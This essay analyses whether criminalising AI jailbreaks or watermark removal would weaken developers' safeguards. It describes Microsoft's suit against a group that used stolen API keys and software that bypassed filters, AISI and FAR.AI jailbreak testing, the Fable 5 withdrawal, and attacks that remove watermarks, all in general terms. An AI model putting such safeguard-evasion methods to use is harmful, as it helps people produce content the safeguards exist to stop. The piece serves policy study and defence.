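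Courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office, and the Register stressed how thin the evidence was. The New York ruling that let Reddit's claims over SearchGuard proceed also gives developers an argument, because the court accepted that a system could control access while letting most visitors straight in. But a usage filter differs from SearchGuard in checking the content of a request rather than trying to identify who sent it. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had supported the petition, welcomed the Office's decision but warned that researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

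### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It sued in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a business with two programs, one that gave users a simple screen for requesting images and another that sent their requests to Microsoft with stolen keys. Microsoft accuses the group behind it of making thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

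The software was also designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer, as it sometimes does. It alerted users when the system had rejected a prompt for its content, which Microsoft says helped the group work out how to get past the filters.

Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They sold access along with detailed instructions for making harmful content, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that the company had already obtained a court order to seize a website the group used.

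The complaint makes claims under both the CFAA and Section 1201, but it is mostly about stolen keys, so it isn't much of a test of whether the law protects AI safeguards. The CFAA claim rests on the login system that every customer has to pass. Microsoft even sued three users who had got in with the group's tools but apparently hadn't made anything that broke its rules. None of the defendants was like the subscriber in the earlier example, who pays for an account and gets around the model's safeguards with prompts.

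The Section 1201 claims are less conventional. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is itself a creative work, based partly on "nuanced artistic and safety considerations". But it identifies the API key system as the control that guards this software. It alleges in a single sentence that the defendants also used technical means to circumvent the normal operation of the filters. Microsoft asks for statutory damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and the same amount again for trafficking in the tools.

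Even the part of Microsoft's case about stolen keys could fail under Section 1201. The Copyright Office calls login systems a standard example of an access control, but it reports that most district courts don't treat the unauthorised use of a valid password as circumvention. The same reasoning could cover a stolen key that still works. Microsoft's best answer is that the defendants did more than enter the key, because their software altered the requests and sent the images to an address that the real customer hadn't chosen. Defendants in Iran or Vietnam may never appear in court to dispute any of this, so other developers might not learn much from a Microsoft win.

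The stolen keys resemble the weak safeguards in earlier sections. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, which takes little skill. Most of Microsoft's cloud services use API keys by default, although the company advises customers to use a different login system for serious work. Microsoft also says the thieves ran down balances that customers had paid for. None of this shows that the CFAA made Microsoft careless about keys, and the company did cancel and replace the stolen ones. But customers can defeat API keys, the AI safeguard with the firmest legal protection, by accidentally leaving one in published code.

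### Terms of service

Developers can also forbid jailbreaks by contract. Microsoft's customer agreement does not allow customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products. The subscriber in the earlier example would probably break a term like that, whether or not they violated the CFAA.

In practice, the penalty is losing the account. Microsoft uses software to look for patterns of abuse, keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and lets authorised staff review those the software flags. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before the account is suspended.

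Bans deter some people more than others. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. But when Midjourney banned a researcher who was studying whether its image generator copied films, he opened two more accounts and finished the project. He lost his subscription fees, a loss that would be unlikely to deter a criminal group. A contract also binds only people who have agreed to it. Microsoft accused Storm-2139, its name for the group with the stolen keys, of interfering with its contracts with customers rather than of breach of contract, presumably because the group's members were using those customers' accounts.

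Contracts are less likely than criminal law to reduce a developer's own spending on safeguards, because the developer has to pay for the monitoring needed to ban abusive customers. Detecting and removing those customers is arguably part of the safeguard.

### Bills against copying, but not jailbreaking

Congress has focused more on people who copy AI models than on people who jailbreak them. In a distillation attack, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026 (FDD Action, 2026), would punish foreign companies for doing this to closed American models. It covers querying a model while evading the owner's access controls, in order to replicate the model or train a competitor (LegisLetter, *H.R. 8283*).

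The bill relies on trade restrictions rather than prison. The Commerce Department would identify the attackers and the firms that supply fraudulent accounts to users in restricted countries, and officials would vote on adding them to an export blacklist. The president could also freeze their assets, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*), unanimously according to the Center for Data Innovation. It still wasn't law in July, when Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) supported its aim but called for changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

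On 5 August, four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Banking Committee. Neither bill would affect the subscriber with the password cracker.

These bills would protect developers against a loss that is mainly their own. A company loses sales when a competitor copies its model, so it already has a strong reason to detect mass querying and close fraudulent accounts. When someone jailbreaks a model to write malware, however, most of the harm falls on the people whose computers the malware infects.

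No country seems to have passed a law aimed at jailbreaking or at selling jailbreak tools, and no such bill seems to be before Congress. In July 2026, members of Congress proposed a bill that would penalize developers instead, with fines of up to $2 million a day for companies whose most powerful models lack a kill switch. They did so partly because someone had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, according to The Next Web.

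Other laws punish what people make with a model, whether or not they got past a safeguard to make it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) notes that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content, especially images, is itself illegal in some places. These laws deter some of the worst uses of a jailbreak without giving the developer's safeguard any special legal protection.

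### Which safeguards the law protects

The table covers the two federal statutes and leaves out watermarks, which raise different laws.

| What someone does | Protection under the CFAA | Protection under Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen access key | Firm | Doubtful, since a stolen key is still valid |
| Opens a new account after a clear ban | Fairly firm | Probably none |
| Tampers with a request so that a filter doesn't run | Likely but untested | Doubtful |
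| Rewords a request so that a filter lets it through | Doubtful | Probably none |
| Talks a model out of refusing | Doubtful, and weaker than for a filter | Probably none |
| Retrains a downloaded model so that it stops refusing | Almost none | Probably none |

The last row concerns models that anyone can download. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that removing the safeguards from such a model isn't hacking, because the developer has already handed over the whole model. The Copyright Office was also doubtful, partly because retraining a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals.

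American law therefore helps developers control who uses a model more than it helps them control what the model will say. That could affect which safeguards they choose, much as Reese expected copyright owners to prefer the controls that Section 1201 protected best. A developer that wants legal backing for its limits on dangerous answers could restrict the riskiest abilities to customers it has checked. Microsoft already does something similar by giving only approved customers full control over its content filters. A thief who uses one of those customers' keys to get an unfiltered answer has clearly broken the law, but a subscriber who gets the same answer from the filtered version through prompting alone may not have.

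## Would criminalising jailbreaks weaken refusal training and usage filters?

A legislature could settle that uncertainty by making it a crime to jailbreak an AI model. Whether developers would then neglect their safeguards depends on why they build them now. Two papers that predate ChatGPT seem to conflict on that question.

### Two arguments about incentives

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) argued in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that a narrower CFAA would make AI systems more secure. They expected the Supreme Court's ruling in Van Buren to stop American courts from treating a breach of a website's terms of service as a crime, as some did at the time. Companies that couldn't rely on their terms to deter attackers would then have a "powerful incentive" to build stronger technical protection.

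That is a prediction about crowding out, but the law protected written rules. A company that loses legal protection for its terms can get some back by building a technical barrier, because people who break through one can be punished even on the narrow reading. A ban on jailbreaking would protect a barrier that already exists, so we can't simply reverse the argument to conclude that a ban would weaken the barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues also doubted that the CFAA covered anything much like a jailbreak. They thought someone who alters an input to get the answer they want probably broke no law even on the broad reading, although they assumed the terms of service didn't forbid it.

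The Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in 2021, and some developers have since built much stronger safeguards. This is weak evidence that the ruling helped, because models also became able to help with serious cyberattacks in those years. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that ordinary users don't read terms of service and serious criminals ignore them, so security researchers are the most likely to obey them.

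Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) raised the opposite worry in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*: developers might have less legal reason to make AI systems robust if the law doesn't treat tricking them as hacking. Someone might trick a driverless car, for example, by altering a stop sign so that the car reads it as a speed limit. The FTC expects companies to take reasonable measures against hacking, but if tricking isn't hacking, it might not regard a model that is easy to trick as insecure.

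Calo and colleagues wanted companies to make their systems resist tricks, but they didn't want prosecutors to treat every trick as hacking, because that could expose researchers and people who wear make-up to fool facial recognition to prosecution. They saw that these aims were in tension, and suggested that the FTC could treat poor resilience to known tricks as an unfair practice without having to decide that the person using the trick is a hacker.

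The two papers are compatible because one is about laws against jailbreaking and the other is about developers' duties. A country could leave jailbreaking legal and still penalise developers whose models are too easy to jailbreak. It could also criminalise jailbreaking and require nothing of developers, which would give them the least reason to invest in safeguards. In practice, though, criminalising jailbreaking may make it harder to penalise developers. American regulators declined to order a recall of Hyundais and Kias partly because the danger came from criminals, and developers could make the same argument if jailbreaking were a crime.

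### Who loses when a jailbreak works?

Most of the harm from a serious jailbreak would fall on third parties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the cyberattacks that the company most wants to prevent, including a break-in at international banks that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI wouldn't bear that loss unless a court or a government made it pay. The victims might never find out which model the attackers used.

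AI developers face less pressure from customers to make safeguards robust than companies in other industries do. A car buyer benefits from a good immobiliser, but someone who pays for a chatbot gains almost nothing when it refuses to help other people write malware, and loses something when its safeguards block a harmless request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users had called the company's safeguards too broad. Anthropic had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this carried "real costs" with customers.

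The incentives are different when the customer is the victim, as in indirect prompt injection, which turns a customer's own AI assistant against them. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through search and other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 for resistance and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. On its test of jailbreaks against the model without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent predecessors. This is a bit like the phone carriers, who stopped cloning but left calls easy to overhear. However, OpenAI also relies on filters to stop jailbreaks, and it made those stricter.

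A developer that bore only the direct costs of a jailbreak might spend nothing on robustness, like the maker in the earlier example that bore a hundredth of the loss. The law would then have no spending to reduce. But some developers do spend a lot on robustness, so other pressures must be giving them more to lose from a jailbreak.

### What robustness costs

Usage filters have become cheaper to run. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks in testing from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The version Anthropic described in January 2026 adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

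The saving comes mainly from filtering in two stages. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a filter that takes more. If strong filtering adds only 1% to computing costs, a developer has little to gain by switching it off, even if a new law deters many attackers.

Those figures are for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers need to ask. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers want much of the same help. For example, Anthropic aims to block penetration testing on Claude Fable 5, although security professionals do it legitimately. Its controls aren't yet good enough to limit such help to people it trusts. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to make it less likely to miss dangerous ones. OpenAI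 says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and it lets blocked users retry their request on a weaker model.

The main drawback of a strong cyber filter may be that it annoys customers. A developer can reduce this annoyance by narrowing the filter's safety margin, without cutting its safety budget or dismissing staff. If criminalising jailbreaks did lead developers to weaken their safeguards, they would probably narrow this margin first, and a study of security spending would not detect the change.

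Refusal training has no comparable running cost because it is part of the model, but it can make the model refuse too much. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to the most severe requests 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It avoided refusing harmless requests 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. The newer model was therefore slightly less safe by itself but considerably more useful to biologists.

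Anthropic reported similarly mixed results for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but the company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the version with extra safeguards. Weaker refusals don't necessarily make the product easier to misuse if filters catch what the model lets through. Anyone looking for crowding out would therefore have to test refusals and filters together as well as separately.

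A ban on jailbreaking would probably affect refusal training less than it would affect filters. Many people who want something harmful just ask for it, which isn't circumvention, so the developer would still need the model to refuse them. Filters also catch plain requests, but much of the money spent on making them robust goes on stopping people who try to get around them, the people a ban would target.

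### How hard are current models to jailbreak?

The most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject instead of just one or two. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its new filters without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find one high-risk flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-risk flaw as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

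That is a good result, but it depends on who was attacking. The paid testers had found no universal jailbreaks in an earlier version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find some in that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and reports flaws to their developers, has usually needed much less time to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, that time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, but only for certain kinds of request.

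The 2026 figures are mostly for cyberattacks:

| Model | AISI's result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Universal jailbreak within six hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer tasks within days |
| GPT-5.6, July | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours |

The first two results come from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, and the third comes from OpenAI. CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal, and Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal one. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI had help that a real attacker wouldn't get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live information about what the filters had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

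Ordinary attackers have a harder time with the best models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automatically combining known techniques. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one, if one exists, at more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the subjects tested, and $24 in cybersecurity alone. These figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, so they don't contradict AISI's success against GPT-5.6.

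All four developers are American companies protected by the same hacking laws, so the gap of more than a hundredfold between them must have some other cause. FAR.AI attributes it to investment, because every weakness it found involved a known type of attack for which defences already existed. Similarly, Hyundai and Kia left out immobilisers while competitors subject to the same theft laws fitted them.

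### Why some developers invest

Company safety frameworks are one reason. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and the company judged that GPT-5.6 had reached that level in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes assessments under a similar policy. These frameworks are largely self-imposed promises. Google and xAI, which makes Grok, have published frameworks too, so having one evidently isn't enough.

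Outside testing strengthens the promises. Developers pay outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties, and AISI tests some models before release. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attack team, says that when AISI reports a problem, developers "try to fix it, report something back to us." OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

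Testing mainly strengthens safeguards against the kinds of misuse that testers look for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, the speaker said the team needed only about ten minutes to get a model to comply with some harmful requests, though it was far more robust against others, because companies had concentrated on a subset of misuse. That may be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it also suggests that developers respond to particular pressures rather than making their models as hard to jailbreak as they can.

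### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak had consequences for Anthropic far more serious than embarrassment. On 9 June, the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

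SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't real. A report from Amazon researchers had more serious consequences. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The report reached American officials, who wanted the model withdrawn. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check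 users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. The administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and feared that hostile actors could use such methods. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Every other model the company tested, including some of its own much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

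On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the directive. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

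Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

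Nobody has published what the withdrawal cost. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove noted that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could hinder the sale. Even a small chance of another shutdown would justify a lot of spending on filters.

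The directive was a crude way to encourage robustness. It applied to a developer whose safeguards later tied for best in FAR.AI's comparison, and no similar order seems to have followed FAR.AI's much worse findings about Grok and Gemini. The government may reasonably have cared more about the underlying model's capabilities than about how hard it was to jailbreak. But a developer can respond to that concern either by protecting its most capable models better or by holding them back. If it can't tell in advance how robust its safeguards must be, it may also block far more harmless requests than necessary.

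### Would a criminal ban change these motives?

The Fable 5 directive followed a report by researchers, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to harm. A developer in that position faces consequences for the flaws that testers find, even if no criminal uses them. Deterring criminals does not reduce those consequences.

A variation on the earlier model shows why that matters. Suppose testers make 100 attempts a year to jailbreak an AI model, and each success costs the developer $0.5 million on average in repairs, lost sales and trouble with the government. Criminals make another 1,000 attempts, which cost the developer nothing. With q = e^(−r), the developer spends $3.9 million, 2% of attempts succeed, and criminals succeed 20 times.

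Now suppose a ban deters a tenth of the criminals' attempts, which is close to the effect Hui, Kim and Wang found for the Convention on Cybercrime. If testers carry on as before, the developer spends the same amount and criminals get through 18 times. If the ban also halves the testing, the developer cuts its spending to $3.2 million and 4% of attempts succeed. Criminals then get through 36 times, nearly twice as often as without the ban.

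The assumption that testing falls by half is invented, but some decline is plausible because security researchers in the 2016 survey reported fearing legal action. A ban would affect only people who test models without the developer's permission, so it wouldn't affect AISI.

A ban would also deter hobbyists who publish jailbreaks under traceable names. FAR.AI found that some of its successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in about fifteen minutes on public forums and code repositories. If those posts disappeared, a casual attacker would have to work harder. But copies would survive abroad, as copies of DeCSS did, and the hostile actors who worried the American government in June would have little reason to fear an American prosecutor.

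A ban on jailbreaking would probably benefit the developers with the weakest safeguards most. Many casual attackers can break a model if it costs only $58, and the law can deter some of them. When a jailbreak takes an expert several days, the main threat is from experts, who are harder to deter. A ban might therefore help a careless developer avoid the bad publicity that would otherwise push it to catch up. Such a developer has little safeguard spending to cut, so the harm would be that it doesn't make improvements it otherwise would have.

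Criminal penalties and robust filters could also reinforce each other. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so every failed attempt can leave a record. Suppose each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the police identify the attacker, who then pays a $50,000 fine. If a filter fails after 10 attempts, the expected penalty is about $50. If it takes 2,000 attempts, the expected penalty is about $9,000. A stronger filter would then deter attackers by increasing their risk of being caught, as well as by taking more of their time.

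The effect of criminalising jailbreaks depends on whether developers know who their users are. OpenAI already reviews accounts that show repeated signs of misuse, and it verifies the identity of people who want fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. But Anthropic couldn't tell which of Fable 5's users were foreign nationals, so it presumably couldn't have given the police reliable names for many users. Without better identification, a ban would add little to developers' existing power to close accounts.

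A criminal ban probably wouldn't make Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards much less robust, as long as governments and outside testers kept up the pressure on them. The bigger danger is that a ban would weaken that pressure, by discouraging uninvited testing or making it easier for a developer to blame the criminal. The American government didn't accept that excuse in June, when it acted against the developer even though breaking into computers with a model's help was already a crime.

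### Models that anyone can download

Users have more control over refusal training and filters in an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers. They can choose not to run a filter, and they can retrain the model so that it stops refusing. Extra spending by the developer on these safeguards therefore adds little protection against anyone with the necessary skill. The developer has little reason to spend much on them with or without a ban on jailbreaking, so a ban could not reduce that spending by much.

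A developer also can't repair an open-weight model the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5. It can publish a safer version, but it can't add a filter to copies on other people's machines or take those copies back. It has no record of failed attempts either. A government trying to punish people for removing a model's refusals at home would have as much trouble finding them as it had finding people who listened to cellular calls.

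A ban on distributing altered models would be easier to enforce, at least against websites that host them openly. Like other bans on tools, it could keep one skilled person's work from reaching thousands of others. But it would have to make allowances for people who accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

Robust safeguards on hosted models are worth less if an attacker can get similar help from a model without them. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in the Fable 5 dispute, comes from a Chinese company that has let people download its Kimi K2 models. Developers of downloadable models make their most important safety decision before release, when they choose whether to publish a model that could do serious harm once somebody removes its refusals. A ban on jailbreaking could affect that choice even if it doesn't affect refusal training, because a developer might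 be more comfortable publishing a dangerous model if the law held whoever unlocked it responsible.

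## Would banning watermark removal weaken AI watermarks?

The developer of a hosted model can monitor attacks on it and fix the weaknesses they reveal, but it can't do this for a watermark once the marked text or picture leaves its system. People can try to remove the mark on their own computers, where failed attempts leave no record, so removal is even harder to punish than jailbreaking. A ban could still lead developers to spend less on watermarks, but they may not have been spending much anyway, because they lose very little when a mark is removed.

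### Three ways to mark AI content

A language model writes by choosing one likely word after another. When several words would fit, it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude models now make this choice using a secret key and the preceding few words. The text still reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

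*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's image watermark. The system adds a faint pattern after a model generates the image, so it doesn't depend on which model was used.

Provenance data is a note attached to a file, recording which system made the file and sometimes when. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Software signs the note cryptographically, so people can tell if somebody has changed it. But people can remove the whole note, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, and ordinary handling often removes it by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists re-saving, format conversion and screenshots among the causes. Social media platforms routinely strip these notes from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security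 threats in generative AI.

### How many words signal a watermark?

The simplest kind of text watermark uses a favoured list. Before each word, the secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the model leans towards the favoured half. (Claude's method is different but relies on the same kind of statistical evidence.)

If a person wrote a 200-word text without AI, about 100 of the words would be on the favoured list by chance. The count would typically differ from 100 by about 7, which is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, so a count of 107 would not suggest AI use. About one human text in 350 would reach 120, so a university that used 120 as its threshold and checked 10,000 such essays would wrongly accuse about 28 students. Only about one in 75,000 would reach 130, so 130 would be a much safer threshold.

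Suppose a watermarked model puts 70% of its words on the list, or 140 out of 200. If a student replaces a quarter of the words, half the replacements land on the list by chance and the count falls to 130, which is just enough to detect. If the student replaces half the words, the count falls to 120, which is too few. The real counts would probably be lower, because changing a word also changes the list for the words after it.

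Longer texts give much better evidence. Having 60% of the words on the list is weak evidence in a text of 200 words, but in a text of 800 it would happen by chance only about once in 100 million. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that the drafters of Europe's code of practice discussed a minimum length with major developers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Factual passages and computer code also carry less of a watermark than an essay does, because they leave the model less choice of words. A model has no choice in completing "2 + 2 =", for example.

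### How well do the marks survive?

Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its text watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation can make the mark undetectable. Some outputs from six older Claude models may not carry it reliably. A detected mark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text, since Claude may have translated something a person wrote.

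Image watermarks seem to be sturdier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* says that SynthID's image watermark survives over 99% of common edits, and that another design survives printing and photographing the picture. But *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a study in which even basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal, and another in which attackers removed invisible watermarks without spoiling the picture. These findings may be compatible, because a weakened signal can still be detectable and a deliberate attack isn't a common edit. They suggest that a high score on ordinary edits is a poor guide to how well a watermark will resist deliberate removal.

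There are also theoretical limits on how strong a watermark can be. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports a proof by Christ and colleagues that a perfectly undetectable watermark needs a cryptographic secret, and adds that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who can see the system's inner workings. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved more broadly that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark with little loss of quality, even when the key stays secret. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered version is still good, and to make changes that often keep it good and eventually lead to a wide range of good versions.

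The assumptions are fairly realistic for most text and images, and will probably become more realistic as AI gets better at judging and editing them. But the proof doesn't show that removal is cheap or easy. A legislature can still require a watermark that takes some effort to remove, which would stop many casual deceivers, even though it can't sensibly require one that nobody can remove.

### Who has to do what

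The main laws differ in whether they restrict the people who remove marks, the companies that make them, or the platforms in between.

| Law | Who may not remove marks | Must the mark resist removal? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025 | Anyone acting maliciously, and anyone supplying tools for it | Not expressly | Left to other laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), in force since 2 August 2026 | Nobody | Yes, as far as technically feasible | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
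| California AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026 | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Yes, as far as technically feasible | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
| US COPIED Act, a bill introduced in April 2025 | Large platforms, and anyone furthering a deceptive business practice | Yes, if the user chose to add it | FTC and state enforcement, and private suits by owners of marked works |
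| Section 1202 of US copyright law, enacted in 1998 | Anyone who knows or should know that it will help copyright infringement | No | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation in civil suits, and possible prison for wilful violations for gain |

China combines the broadest ban with a weak technical requirement. Its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. The Measures require developers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, which a screenshot destroys, but only encourage them to use watermarks. A developer can therefore get the full protection of the ban with a label that's very easy to lose. The Measures also require visible labels on many kinds of content. A user can ask for a copy without one, but the developer must then keep a log for at least six months, which could help the authorities find someone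 who misuses the copy.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make their marks "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" but doesn't punish users who remove them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how developers can comply. Those who sign it generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, although plain text needs only the watermark. Their terms of use must forbid tampering with the metadata, though developers of open-source models only have to tell users that leaving it alone is good practice. Signatories also may not sell or advertise tools for circumventing marks.

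The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) makes large developers put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. If a developer discovers that a company licensing its model has disabled the marking, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't add the disclosure. This is an unusual way to reach open-weight models, whose users can often run them without the developer's marking system.

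The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, would ban the removal of provenance information and require developers to make it "not easily removed." But developers would only have to give users the option of adding this information, and the robustness requirement would apply only if a user chose to add it. Someone making a fake to deceive people would presumably decline. The bill is better suited to protecting artists who want to mark their own work.

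Section 1202 applies even less well to AI labels. It protects information such as the author's name and the terms for using a work, and a label that identifies a picture as AI-generated may not qualify. American law also generally denies copyright to a picture made entirely by AI, so removing its label may not conceal any infringement.

### Who loses when a label disappears?

If a fake video persuades someone to send money to a fraudster, the victim bears the loss, and the developer of the video model probably never hears about it. A weak watermark harms the developer even less than a weak refusal does, because testers and governments have so far reacted much more strongly to jailbreaks than to watermark removal.

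Developers can lose business if their watermarks work well. According to Uuk's summary of a Politico article, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know it's AI-generated. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark ready but hadn't released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

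Developers' behaviour fits these incentives. Uuk says efforts to mark AI content were largely voluntary before August 2026. Anthropic says it introduced its text watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. It announced the watermark through its help centre, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* cites this as a sign that the watermark was "compliance, not a new feature". If a legislature had banned watermark removal in 2023 and done nothing else, most developers would have had almost no spending on text watermarks to cut.

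Google is an exception, because it was developing and using SynthID well before the European duty applied. It also runs a search engine and YouTube, so it may be harmed more than other developers when unlabelled fakes spread. It would therefore be the developer most likely to respond to a removal ban by spending less on its watermark, though it would still want to find AI content that people post without meaning to deceive anyone.

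If every developer has a duty to watermark, none has to worry about losing customers to a rival without watermarks. A developer that marks its output only to avoid a fine has to spend enough to satisfy the regulator, however many people try to remove the marks. A removal ban wouldn't reduce that spending directly, but it could do so indirectly if legislators accepted a weaker duty because the ban seemed to deal with the problem.

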